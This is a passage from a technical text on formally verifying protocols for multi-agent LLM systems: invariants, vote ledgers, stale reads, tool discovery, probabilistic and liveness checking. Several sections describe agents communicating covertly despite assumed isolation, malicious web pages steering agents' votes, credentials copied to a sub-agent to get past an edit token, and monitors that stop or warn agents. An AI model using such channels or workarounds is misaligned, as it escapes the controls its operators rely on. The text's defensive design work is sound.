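Tools like IC3PO describe a state with a fixed set of relations. In ToyConsensus, the voting protocol from an earlier section, two relations record which node has voted for which value and which values the protocol has decided on. With three nodes and three values, a state consists of twelve facts, each true or false. The rules, the safety property and the invariant all refer to these facts or to conditions defined from them.

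The simulation condition requires each fact to have a definite value in the running system. This is easy to ensure for "node 2 has voted for A" if code records votes. But suppose the model has a variable for "the reviewer has agreed", and the reviewer writes, "Looks good once the error handling is fixed." The coordinator might treat this as approval while the author treats it as a request for changes. They would then disagree about the value of what the model represents as a single variable.

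A reviewer can also withdraw agreement, for example by writing, "Actually, hold off on this." If the model has no step for withdrawing agreement, the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

Making agreement a tool call solves both problems. The reviewer calls a tool named approve with the patch's identifier, and code records the call. The model's variable now means "the reviewer made this call", which can be checked exactly. Withdrawing agreement becomes a second tool call, with its own step in the model.

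If reviewers must write in ordinary language, an LLM can classify each reply once, and code can store the verdict for everyone to use. The protocol model must allow the classifier to return either verdict for any reply. An invariant could still guarantee that no patch merges without a recorded approval, but not that the reviewer meant to approve the patch.

### A voter that forgets

In ToyConsensus, a node may vote only if it has not voted before. An ordinary program can check this in a stored variable, but an LLM agent may have to rely on its context. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes how coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can replace earlier parts of a long context with a summary. If the summary leaves out the agent's vote, the agent may vote again because its context no longer shows the first one.

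Take three nodes, and let any two of them form a quorum, a group large enough to decide. The following run decides on both A and B:

| Step | Votes the nodes remember | Votes the nodes have cast | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 votes for A | 1: A | 1: A | |
| Node 2 votes for A | 1: A, 2: A | 1: A, 2: A | |
| Nodes 1 and 2 decide on A | 1: A, 2: A | 1: A, 2: A | A |
| Node 2 loses its record | 1: A | 1: A, 2: A | A |
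| Node 2 votes for B | 1: A, 2: B | 1: A, 2: A and B | A |
| Node 3 votes for B | 1: A, 2: B, 3: B | 1: A, 2: A and B, 3: B | A |
| Nodes 2 and 3 decide on B | 1: A, 2: B, 3: B | 1: A, 2: A and B, 3: B | A, B |

The proof that Goel and Sakallah obtained with IC3PO relies on A₁ (no node has voted for two different values) and A₂ (every decided value has a quorum whose nodes have all voted for it). Which one fails depends on what "has voted" means in the model:

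- **If it means the node's current memory,** A₂ fails when node 2 loses its record. A is decided, but only node 1 still remembers voting for it. A₁ holds throughout, because node 2 never remembers two votes at once.
- **If it means every vote actually cast,** A₁ fails when node 2 votes for B. Losing the record doesn't change the votes cast, but the node checks its faulty memory before voting. A₂ holds throughout, because A has the votes of nodes 1 and 2, and B has those of nodes 2 and 3.

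IC3 could find a run like this one if the model included a step for forgetting. IC3PO's proof is still correct without that step, but it applies only to nodes that never forget.

A vote ledger kept by code restores the proof. Agents vote through a tool call, and the code rejects the call if the ledger already contains a vote from that agent. The code never deletes a vote, and it decides on a value only when the ledger shows a quorum for it. Node 2 can still lose the record of its vote from its context, but if it then tries to vote for B, the code rejects the vote because the ledger still contains its first one.

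The ledger follows the original ToyConsensus rules, so A₁ and A₂ both hold again and the proof covers any number of nodes.

The code must check for an earlier vote and record the new one in one indivisible operation. The code itself must also identify the voter. If node 2 could restart under a new name and vote again, the effect would be the same as if it had forgotten its first vote. Reminding agents of their votes in the prompt would make repeated votes rarer, but a proof could not rely on it.

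### Acting on information that has changed

An agent can remember exactly what it read and still act on outdated information. Khan models this by dividing each operation on shared memory into three phases:

1. **Read:** the agent receives the current values of some memory cells and the list of available tools.
2. **Generate:** the LLM works out what to write and which tools to call.
3. **Write:** the system saves the agent's changes to shared memory in one indivisible step.

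Other agents can change the same cells during the second phase. Khan uses the term "stale generation" for cases where one agent reads a cell, another writes a different value to it, and the first agent then saves its work. In Khan's constructed example, an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. The user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is working, but the agent books the flight for 14 June.

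A model that treats reading, deciding and writing as a single step would miss this error. A consistent snapshot of memory at the start isn't enough to prevent it, because the snapshot can become outdated before the agent writes. The system has to prevent changes to that memory before the write or check for them when the agent writes.

Khan built three runtimes, programs that manage the agents' access to shared memory. The locking runtime reserves the relevant cells before an agent reads them. Serializable snapshot isolation lets agents work without locks, but rejects an operation if anything the agent read has since changed. The third runtime, a default version of snapshot isolation, skips this check for operations that write nothing.

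Using Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, Khan proved that the first two runtimes always prevent stale generation. The default version does so only if every operation writes something. The locking proof includes the invariant that each cell has at most one holder, which is essentially the safety property of the edit token. Verus checks invariants that people supply and does not search for them as IC3 does. The proofs also assume that the Rust library lock protecting the shared memory works correctly.

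### How often agents act on stale information

Khan tested the runtimes with GPT-4o, now an old model, in 100 sessions for each combination. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation:

| Workload | No protection | Locking | Default snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
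| Three agents handle a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

These workloads were engineered, so the rates don't measure how common the problem is in practice. In the first workload, both agents had to read the document before either changed it, which guaranteed a stale read. The 3% came from agents that read an old ticket and passed on their conclusions without writing to shared memory, the case the default version doesn't check.

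In more natural tests, the rate of stale generation differed greatly depending on whether agents shared data they could change. Khan ran six scenarios modelled on published examples for two agent frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions without one. It was also absent from 600 recorded runs in MAST-Data, a public collection of multi-agent traces, but few of those runs involved agents reading and then changing shared data, and Khan's software could not process the other half of the collection. A developer can therefore learn more from how agents share data than from an average rate of stale generation.

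A stale read doesn't always matter. Khan reran agents' decisions with the up-to-date value and recorded how often the decision changed:

- The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases.
- An engineer resolving tickets decided differently in 18 of 33 cases. The engineer could also read the ticket itself, which often contained enough information.
- The editor's decision never changed in 100 cases, because its text didn't depend on what it had read.

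Snapshot isolation added about 8% more tokens on one workload, in a comparison that matched sessions by random seed. Locking had its highest overhead on the support tickets, at 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When many agents competed for the same data, snapshot isolation's overhead grew with the number of rejected operations, by roughly one extra generation per rejection.

### Other errors in shared state

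Khan also formalises three other errors. The next section covers one of them, in which an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the agent can call it.

Another, the causal cascade, occurs when an agent builds on work that someone later retracts. In 600 sessions with three LLMs, Khan had agents execute plans that a supervisor could withdraw. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans, and a runtime that tracks dependencies cancelled the dependent work every time. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly shows that the runtime works with real agents. Because of the cancellations, only 80% of the executors' work survived.

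In the third error, tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave GPT-4o mini a five-step database task, and the calls took effect out of order in 22 of 30 runs. In some, the fastest call directed live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order, so a person reading it would not notice. Running the calls one at a time eliminated the problem. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the exact rate is weak evidence about real systems, but the framework allows the error.

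These proofs apply to particular runtimes, and some designs in the paper have only bounded checks. For a variant of CodeCRDT, a system in which agents write code in parallel, a model checker found no stale generation with three agents before reaching its time limit. Khan notes that extending such results to larger systems would take an inductive argument, the kind IC3PO searches for.

### Does the proof need a deterministic LLM?

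Khan assumes that an LLM's output depends only on its inputs, so the same memory contents and tools always lead to the same actions. The paper calls this assumption "load-bearing". Real LLMs usually sample their output at random, which might seem to undermine the proofs.

The proofs don't use the assumption. They let an agent write any value after reading any data, much as the unconstrained-choice model lets an agent choose any permitted step. A runtime that rejects every write based on outdated data does so regardless of how the LLM produced the write.

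Determinism matters only for what a stale read implies about the agent's decision. Khan's detector compares the value an agent read with the value another agent wrote afterwards. If they differ, the agent might have decided differently with the newer value. One rerun would show whether a deterministic LLM does so, but a random one requires many reruns to estimate the probability. Even a deterministic LLM can give the same answer to two different inputs, so assuming determinism would not by itself show that a stale read changed the decision. Khan therefore had to measure this separately, with the results above.

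### Why unlimited notes make an agent unpredictable

Memory also limits what anyone can prove about the agents themselves. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an LLM with unlimited external memory can carry out any computation. Without such memory, a deterministic LLM that reads a limited amount of text is a finite-state machine.

Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a simple store of named values. In each cycle, the system retrieves a prompt from the store, gives it to the LLM, and saves the values that the LLM's answer assigns. The answer also determines the next prompt. The surrounding program only finds and replaces text and updates a counter, so it isn't powerful enough to do the computation by itself.

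The prompts make the system imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can simulate every other Turing machine. Each cycle must correctly imitate one step, and there are only 29 cases. Schuurmans checked all of them with the LLM set to always choose its most likely output, so by induction the imitation stays correct for any number of steps. The LLM needed no extra training, but the prompts were fragile, and some other LLMs failed.

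Later work made clearer how much depends on the system around the LLM. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length. They also prove that agents built from such transformers, with memory and simple tools, can imitate any Turing machine. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reaches the same level without external memory, by letting the LLM generate text without limit. Cui and colleagues compare several arrangements, all with a fixed transformer and a limited context:

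| How the system handles text that does not fit in the context | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| It replaces old text with a summary | No more than a finite-state machine |
| It moves through the text and adds one token per step | Anything that needs memory proportional to the input |
| It moves through the text and adds up to two tokens per step | Anything a Turing machine can compute |
| It reads and writes unlimited external memory | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

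An agent that keeps a notes file is closest to the last row, so it could run an arbitrary program in its notes and call a tool only if the program halts. No general method can predict whether such an agent will ever make the call, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

This argument rules out a method that works for every agent and every input, but people can still prove things about particular agents or estimate how often they misbehave. *SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorization in agent systems, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the argument that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. Real storage is also finite, which makes the question decidable in principle, though usually far beyond what a verifier could handle.

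A guarded protocol avoids the problem because its proof doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. In the edit-token protocol, an agent claims the token by calling the tool take. Suppose agent 2 runs a program in its notes and will call take if the program halts. If agent 2 calls take without a grant, the code rejects the call. If it has a grant, taking the token is a permitted step. If it never calls take, nothing changes. The invariant holds in every case, even though it may be impossible to find out which one will occur.

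The vote ledger works the same way. With three nodes and two values, it needs six variables for votes and two for decisions, so it has at most 256 states however long the agents' notes become. *SoK* warns that outside text can turn an agent's authorized abilities against its users, and the ledger does not prevent that. A malicious web page could still lead all three nodes to vote for a bad patch.

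This protection depends on keeping the protocol's state out of the agents' notes. If the rules relied on what each node had written about its own votes, a proof would have to cover everything the nodes might write. Deciding whether an arbitrary agent ever erases its vote is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

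## When agents, tools and channels are not fixed in advance

A proof "for any number of agents" normally covers only runs in which that number stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a third agent joining a team of two partway through. Real teams do grow during a run, for example when Cursor's planners start sub-planners. Agents can also gain new tools, roles or channels, and an operator can replace the LLM behind them.

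### Agents that join or leave

A simple model of joining starts with a pool of identities, most of them inactive. For the edit token, we add a variable a(x), meaning "agent x is active", and a step "join x" that requires a(x) to be false and makes it true. Starting a sub-agent is the same step, but it also requires the agent starting it to be active. Grants, takes and releases now also require a(x).

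N is now the size of the pool, which can be much larger than the number of active agents. Any run that ends in a violation has finitely many steps, so it starts finitely many agents, and some finite pool is large enough to supply them. A protocol that is safe for every pool size is therefore safe for a team that keeps growing.

The edit-token proof needs no new search. Joining changes none of the variables f, g(x) and h(x), so an agent that hasn't joined affects the token no differently from one that has joined and done nothing. The other steps have the same effects as before, under stricter conditions. Every step of the new model is therefore a step of the old one or leaves the old variables unchanged. This is the simulation condition, so the six quantified statements also hold in the new model.

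Leaving needs more care. When agent x leaves, the code must cancel any grant to x, or take back its token, in the same operation that makes f true. If the code makes f true but leaves g(x) true, another agent can get the token, and a new agent that later joins under x's old identity can take the old grant. Two agents then hold the token, much as with the five-minute timeout.

Joining can also break a protocol whose rules depend on who is in the group. In ToyConsensus with three reviewers, any two form a quorum. Reviewers 1 and 2 vote for patch A, and the protocol decides on it. Reviewers 4 and 5 then join, so a quorum is now any three of the five. Reviewers 3, 4 and 5 vote for patch B, and the protocol decides on that too. Nobody votes twice, and each decision has a quorum at the time. But the two quorums share no member, and the proof assumes that any two quorums share one.

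The easiest remedy is to fix the list of reviewers when voting on a patch opens and let newcomers vote only on later patches. Each decision is then an ordinary ToyConsensus instance with constant membership. If the group has to change while a decision is open, the protocol needs rules for changing membership. Such rules can be hard to verify, as Cao and colleagues found with MongoDB's rules.

### Two processes with one identity

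The pool also depends on each running process having its own identity. Suppose agent 1 holds the edit token and starts a sub-agent to fix the tests. The sub-agent uses agent 1's credentials, the secret data that identify a caller to the gateway.

| Step | True variables | Processes that can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | f | None |
| Grant 1 | g1 | None |
| Take 1 | h1 | Agent 1 |
| Agent 1 starts a sub-agent with its own credentials | h1 | Agent 1 and the sub-agent |
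| Both read the file | h1 | Agent 1 and the sub-agent |
| The sub-agent saves its changes | h1 | Agent 1 and the sub-agent |
| Agent 1 saves its version, erasing those changes | h1 | Agent 1 and the sub-agent |

All ten clauses of the invariant hold throughout. The variable e, which becomes true if an agent edits without the token, stays false because the gateway attributes every edit to agent 1. The simulation condition holds too, since nothing after "take 1" changes the variables.

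The developer wants at most one process to be able to edit, but the proof is about identities. Let id(p) be the identity that process p uses. The gateway lets p edit exactly when h(id(p)) is true, and the invariant guarantees that h is true for at most one identity. So at most one process can edit, provided that no two running processes share an identity.

IC3 could find this error in a model that represents processes separately from identities. The model would need a step in which a process starts another process that shares its identity, and the safety property would need to be "no two processes can edit". A violation then takes three steps: grant, take and start.

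A developer can repair the protocol by having the code that starts a sub-agent give it an unused identity from the pool and its own credentials. On every edit, the gateway then checks that the caller is the recorded holder of the token. If the sub-agent becomes agent 3, the gateway rejects its edits until h3 is true, and the existing proof covers it like any other agent. To let agent 1 hand over its token, the developer can add a transfer step that clears h1 and sets h3 in one operation, which preserves "at most one variable is true".

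Separate identities are not enough if the gateway never compares the caller with the holder. Suppose the edit token is a secret string, and the gateway accepts an edit from anyone who supplies it. Agent 1 can copy the string into its instructions to the sub-agent, and then both can edit. *Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, discusses this problem for handles, the strings a server issues to keep track of something between calls. It describes a handle as "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call. A server that doesn't authenticate its callers can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it.

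A2A's specification addresses a similar risk. When agents pass credentials along a chain, every agent in the chain can see them. The specification recommends binding credentials to the agent that requested them, so that no other agent can use them. Keeping credentials out of an LLM's context is also sensible, because an LLM can copy anything in its context into a message.

MCP does not separate the two processes by itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in its July version, so a server can no longer use them to link calls. A request can include the name of the program that sent it, but Zuplo, an API gateway vendor, warns in its MCP glossary that this name is self-reported and unsuitable for security decisions. Any gateway that used sessions to tell processes apart needs another method after upgrading.

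### Finding agents and tools at run time

An agent can find tools and other agents before a task starts, for example by reading a configuration file, or during the task, when it needs something. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers both cases. If discovery happens only before the task, someone can compare the full list of tools with the model before the agents run.

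Under A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Other agents can find the card at a standard web address, in a registry or through their own configuration. After a client logs in, the agent may return a card that lists more skills, so a review of the public card can miss some of them.

A publisher can sign a card digitally, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not how the agent behaves. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a client has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. An operator could therefore replace the LLM without changing the card.

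If the LLM is replaced by another with the same permissions, a proof based on the unconstrained-choice model still holds. The replacement does affect anything that relied on the old LLM's typical behavior, such as the truthful bidding of one of the two LLMs that Albayaydh and Zhao tested.

With MCP, a client requests each server's list of tools, which may change over time and may depend on the caller's authorization. Servers that support change notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed. A client can cache the list for a period the server suggests, such as five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this period a hint and allows the server to change its tools sooner.

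An agent can therefore plan to use a tool that no longer exists, which is one of the errors Khan formalises. This doesn't make the edit-token protocol unsafe, because a call to a missing tool returns an error and changes no variables. But if the release tool disappears while agent 1 holds the token, no other agent can edit.

A tool that changes its behaviour can do more damage. In the MCP specification, a tool's definition includes a name, a description and an input format, but no version number. A server's owner could rewrite a tool called `save_draft` to write directly to the shared file, and the tool list would look the same.

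Names can also be ambiguous. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers may themselves share a name. A gateway that checks only the tool's name could apply one tool's rules to the other. The operator can prevent this by giving each server a unique label and having the gateway check both the label and the tool's name.

Because of these gaps, change notices are not a reliable way to tell when a proof needs rechecking. A safer approach is for the gateway to block every tool until someone has compared it with the model. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, describes a setup at GitHub that could support this. The MCP server there is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions handles write operations, and a gateway shows agents only the tools on an approved list.

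Under an arrangement like GitHub's, a developer could let agents discover read-only tools freely, because the unconstrained-choice model already covers whatever the agents do after reading. But the server's permissions must enforce the read-only limit. A tool's read-only annotation is not enough, and under the MCP specification, clients must not trust such annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

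### Channels missing from the model

When we list the channels between agents in a model, we also assume that there are no others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, that agents people had assumed were isolated had communicated. The infrastructure therefore has to enforce the assumption through network rules, separate storage and separate credentials.

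A developer can test whether a proof needs this assumption by adding a model step in which any agent sends any text to any other. In the edit-token protocol with a gateway that checks the caller, this step changes none of the five variables, so the invariant still holds. If the edit token is instead a secret string that anyone holding it can use, the same step leads to a violation, because one agent can send the string to another.

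Some properties hold only if agents are isolated. In a sealed-bid auction, a proxy can keep bids secret only if they all pass through it, because two bidders with a private channel can tell each other their bids. ToyConsensus depends less on isolation. Reviewers who consult each other privately still can't make the protocol decide on two patches, although their approvals may no longer be independent judgements.

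A permitted channel can also appear during a run. A2A lets a client register a web address where an agent will send task updates. Ghumare notes that the client should expect duplicate deliveries, whereas a model might assume that each message arrives once. If an agent treats every notice of a grant as permission to edit, a duplicate that arrives after it has returned the token will make it start editing again, possibly while another agent holds the token. The gateway blocks these edits because it checks h rather than the notice.

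### When to check the invariant again

A change to the protocol doesn't always require a new search. Let R be the old step relation and Δ the set of new steps. The invariant already passes consecution for R, so if the variables, initial states and safety property stay the same, only the new steps need checking:

Inv ∧ Δ ⇒ Inv′

For the edit token, adding a new kind of step requires six small checks, one for each quantified statement. Removing steps requires none, because every run of the reduced system was already possible before. If new steps introduce new variables, the developer must also specify their initial values and how the old steps affect them.

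Suppose a developer adds a supervisor that can take the token from an agent. This step requires h(x), clears it and sets f, exactly as a release does, so Δ contains nothing new. But suppose the supervisor can also claim the token for itself without first taking it from its holder. If agent 1 holds the token, this step makes a second h variable true and immediately violates safety.

A failed check doesn't always mean the protocol is unsafe, because a different invariant may work. The developer can run IC3 again on the changed model, reusing the old statements that still pass.

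| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| An agent joins under the existing rules with its own identity | Nothing new, if the model includes joining |
| The group whose votes count changes | Whether any two quorums still share a member |
| An agent gets a tool that cannot affect the model's variables or the shared file | That the tool's permissions really prevent this |
| A new tool or role can affect them | The invariant against the new steps |
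| Someone adds a channel | Any assumption that the channel was absent, and how it delivers messages |
| An operator replaces the LLM | Its permissions, and any assumptions about its usual behaviour |
| A developer updates the gateway, the coordinator or a communication standard | Whether the code still matches the model |

Updates to a standard can change which steps are possible. According to Ghumare, servers using version 0.3 of A2A tolerated a direct reply mixed with task updates, while version 1.0 treats this as an error. An agent can support both versions, and a request that doesn't state its version counts as 0.3. A model based only on the 1.0 rules could therefore miss steps that older clients can still trigger.

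For a small protocol, a solver may be able to run these checks in seconds, while the agents are working. But someone first has to write down what a newly discovered tool can do, and the tool's description alone is not good evidence of that. Until then, the gateway can block the tool, so the existing proof still applies.

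## Safety requirements that are not state invariants

IC3 can prove that a system never reaches a state in which some exact condition is false. People also want guarantees about agents that don't have this form:

- **Probability:** fewer than 1% of jobs end with two agents editing the same file.
- **Progress:** every submitted patch eventually gets approved.
- **Information flow:** a supplier learns nothing about the buyer's secret budget.
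- **Meaning:** the advice an agent sends to a customer isn't harmful.

A developer can often turn a progress or information-flow requirement into a state invariant by building a larger model. Checking requirements about probability or meaning depends on measuring how often an LLM or a classifier makes errors.

### How likely a violation is

Suppose an agent breaks a locking rule in 0.1% of its steps and no code stops it. Over 1,000 independent steps, it breaks the rule at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

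The 63% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the agent breaks the rule only in runs where a confusing prompt makes it do so at every step, 0.1% of runs contain an error. If the errors are spread so evenly that no run contains two, every run contains one.

The error rate doesn't matter if a gateway rejects the operation every time, so probabilities are useful mainly for errors that code cannot block.

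*PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) adapts IC3 to Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a transition system in which each choice determines the probabilities of the possible next states. The algorithm searches for a proof that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some threshold λ, whatever choices the agents make.

Take the LLM coordinator that judges from ordinary messages whether the edit token has come back. Suppose each message from the agent holding the token has one of three outcomes:

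- With probability 0.1%, the coordinator mistakes the message for a return, which we count as a violation.
- With probability 9.9%, the agent really returns the token and the job ends.
- With probability 90%, the agent keeps working.

In PrIC3, a frame gives each state a number instead of including or excluding it. The number is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state within a given number of steps. An inductive invariant is a frame F that gives the initial state at most λ, gives every bad state 1, and satisfies this condition for every other state s and every choice a:

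F(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · F(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and P is the probability of each. In the example, F is 1 for a violation and 0 for a finished job. If x is the value of F while the agent is working, the condition becomes x ≥ 0.001 + 0.9x, so x must be at least 0.01. The risk over the whole job is therefore 1%, however long the job lasts. If the agent instead takes the token again after every return and never stops, the condition becomes x ≥ 0.001 + 0.999x. Only x = 1 satisfies this, so a violation is certain to happen eventually.

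For λ = 0, PrIC3 works almost exactly like a version of IC3 that searches in the opposite direction. Other thresholds make the search harder. One run is no longer enough to refute a claim. To disprove a limit of 0.5% in the example, PrIC3 would have to add up the probabilities of seven runs, in which the mistake comes after the first message, the second, and so on up to the seventh. It must also choose how much risk to allow each possible next state, and there are infinitely many ways to divide the total. It makes this choice using rough estimates from a user-supplied method. Poor estimates can delay a proof, but they can't make PrIC3 accept an unsafe system.

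In the experiments, Storm, an established probabilistic model checker, was much faster than PrIC3 on most models. But Storm ran out of time or memory on a simple model with 10¹² states, for which PrIC3 proved a bound of 0.4 in six seconds (the true probability was 0.394). *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (Kori, Ascari and colleagues, 2023) later presented more IC3-style algorithms that apply to MDPs.

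PrIC3 takes every probability in the model as given. A developer who knows only upper and lower bounds can let the probability take any value between them, but the bounds must be correct. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds for individual tools by testing them on labelled examples and calculating a confidence interval. By its formula, a developer needs 2,995 tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that the coordinator errs at most 0.1% of the time. Showing a rate of at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free tests. The test messages must also resemble those the coordinator will receive in use.

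### Models learned from agent traces

Several recent systems estimate the probabilities from records of what agents did. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a proof of concept that watches an agent, counts how often each action leads to each outcome and keeps updating an MDP. Storm then calculates quantities such as the probability that a bug-fixing agent succeeds. A developer has to define the states by hand. Koohestani notes that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths nobody has observed.

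Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, before the agent goes into use. The system first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025). It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that it will stay safe from the current state. If that falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The results for simulated household tasks, using GPT-4o mini, were:

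| Response | Threshold | Unsafe rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings clearly helped in the tests, but test results don't come with a guarantee. ProbGuard's theory guarantees that, given enough traces, the learned model's probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true value, with a chosen confidence. For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces, but Wang and colleagues used 30 per task.

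Even with enough traces, a margin of 10 percentage points is too wide to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next, and an agent's notes can break this assumption. If an agent behaves differently after reading a malicious web page, and no fact records that it has read one, the model averages over both kinds of behaviour, and more traces would not correct that.

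*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a system that tests this assumption. It checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions, and whether the model predicts when runs will succeed. On seven sets of controlled traces, its predictions for unseen runs were off by at most 5.3 percentage points, but it has not yet been validated on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses an LLM to help sort the agent's actions into categories, then infers hidden states from differences in the agent's later behaviour. Both can reveal a poor model, but neither can rule out behaviour missing from the traces.

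None of these systems needs PrIC3 yet. ProbGuard's timing tests go up to 32 states, which an ordinary probabilistic model checker handles easily. The difficulty is getting the right states and probabilities.

### A reviewer who never approves

The requirement that every patch eventually gets approved is a liveness property. Suppose a reviewer keeps rejecting a patch and the author keeps revising and resubmitting it, forever. This run violates the requirement, but no finite part of it does, because at any point the reviewer could still approve the next version.

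In a finite system, an infinite run must return to an earlier state at some point. If liveness fails, there is therefore a run that reaches some state and then loops back to it without making the required progress. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, used this to turn liveness into safety. They add to the model:

- a second copy of the state variables, in which the model may save the current state once, at any moment
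- a flag for whether it has saved a state
- a flag for whether the required event has happened

The new safety property is that the system never returns to the saved state with the event flag still false. This holds exactly when the original liveness property does, so IC3 can search for an invariant of the enlarged model. For the edit token, the model grows from five variables to twelve. The run with the stubborn reviewer violates the new property after two steps:

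| Step | Current state | Saved state | Approved yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Submitted | None | No |
| Save the state, then reject | Under revision | Submitted | No |
| Resubmit | Submitted | Submitted | No |

Newer algorithms split the work into several checks instead of doing it all in one large one. *Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, presents rlive, which runs a series of safety checks to rule out possible violations and uses their results to narrow the remaining search.

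In an unconstrained-choice model, the reviewer can keep rejecting forever, so the property fails. Assuming that the reviewer eventually approves would assume the conclusion. It is more reasonable to assume that the runtime keeps giving every agent a turn. The translation can include this assumption by ignoring loops in which some agent never gets a turn.

The practical solution is to change the protocol. Code can send a patch to a person after three rejections, and treat a missing reply as a rejection after an hour. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) uses such limits in a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Every unfinished stage has a timeout, and each entry can go through only a fixed number of disputes and resubmissions. These limits guarantee that every entry reaches a final state in bounded time, but they don't guarantee approval, and the final state may be "retracted".

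Many agent systems lack even this guarantee. *λ_A* (2026), which draws on 663 agent configurations from GitHub, describes a check that flags group chats with no turn limit and no stopping condition. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues built a tool to find loops in which agents may repeat costly calls or handoffs without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 repositories. Stopping when the agents agree isn't always a good rule. In an example in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), the majority answer changes from 17 to 13 as the agents continue to reason.

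Developers who verify a protocol may check only its safety. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports a TLC check of a protocol for sharing documents among three agents. The check explored about 2,400 states and found no safety violations or deadlocks, but it did not test whether an agent waiting for a document ever receives it.

A protocol can have a clear route to completion and still be too demanding for agents to finish. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a strict protocol that required coding agents to supply exact field names, identifiers and file paths at each stage. No run in the evaluation was finalized. Small error rates compound in such a design. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 required steps right 90% of the time, without retries, would finish only 12% of its tasks.

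### Progress in systems without a size limit

When the state can grow without limit, the loop check can wrongly report progress or wrongly report a lack of it. For example, if each resubmitted patch gets a higher number, the reviewer can keep rejecting it forever without the system ever returning to an earlier state. The check then finds no loop and wrongly reports that the patch makes progress.

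Leaving out the number restores the loop, but leaving out details can cause false alarms in other protocols. *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ticket protocol. Threads take numbered tickets and enter a critical section in order. Inside, each thread works through a finite list of tasks, which can be any length. As long as every thread keeps getting turns, each waiting thread is eventually served. But if the model leaves out how many tasks remain, completing a task can leave the model's state unchanged, and the check wrongly reports a loop. An agent that keeps the edit token while working through a long to-do list would cause the same false alarm.

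Their remedy is to split the proof into two cases, depending on whether some thread eventually enters the critical section and stays there for ever:

- If one does, the proof waits until that thread is inside and then includes its remaining tasks in the model. The number of tasks can only fall, so the thread must leave, which is a contradiction.
- If none does, every thread is outside the critical section again and again. A loop must include such moments, and this rules out the false one.

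This works for protocols that earlier translations could not handle, including ones where new threads can start during a run. But a person still has to supply an inductive invariant, which the tool Ivy uses to derive the cases to split on. Another approach uses a ranking, a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and cannot fall forever. If rejections are limited to three, the number left is a simple ranking. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) applies ranking proofs to systems of any size, including protocols by Dijkstra.

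### Secrets require comparing two runs

Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier for a buyer whose budget is secret. Code compares each quote with the budget and tells the agent to accept or refuse. In one run, the supplier quotes 150 and the agent refuses. This run alone doesn't show whether the answer depended on the budget. To find out, we need to know what the agent would have done with a different budget.

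The usual requirement, called non-interference, is that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, even if their secrets differ. Self-composition turns this into a state invariant by putting two copies of the system into one model:

1. Each copy has its own variables, so the edit-token protocol would have ten instead of five.
2. The copies start in the same state except for the secret.
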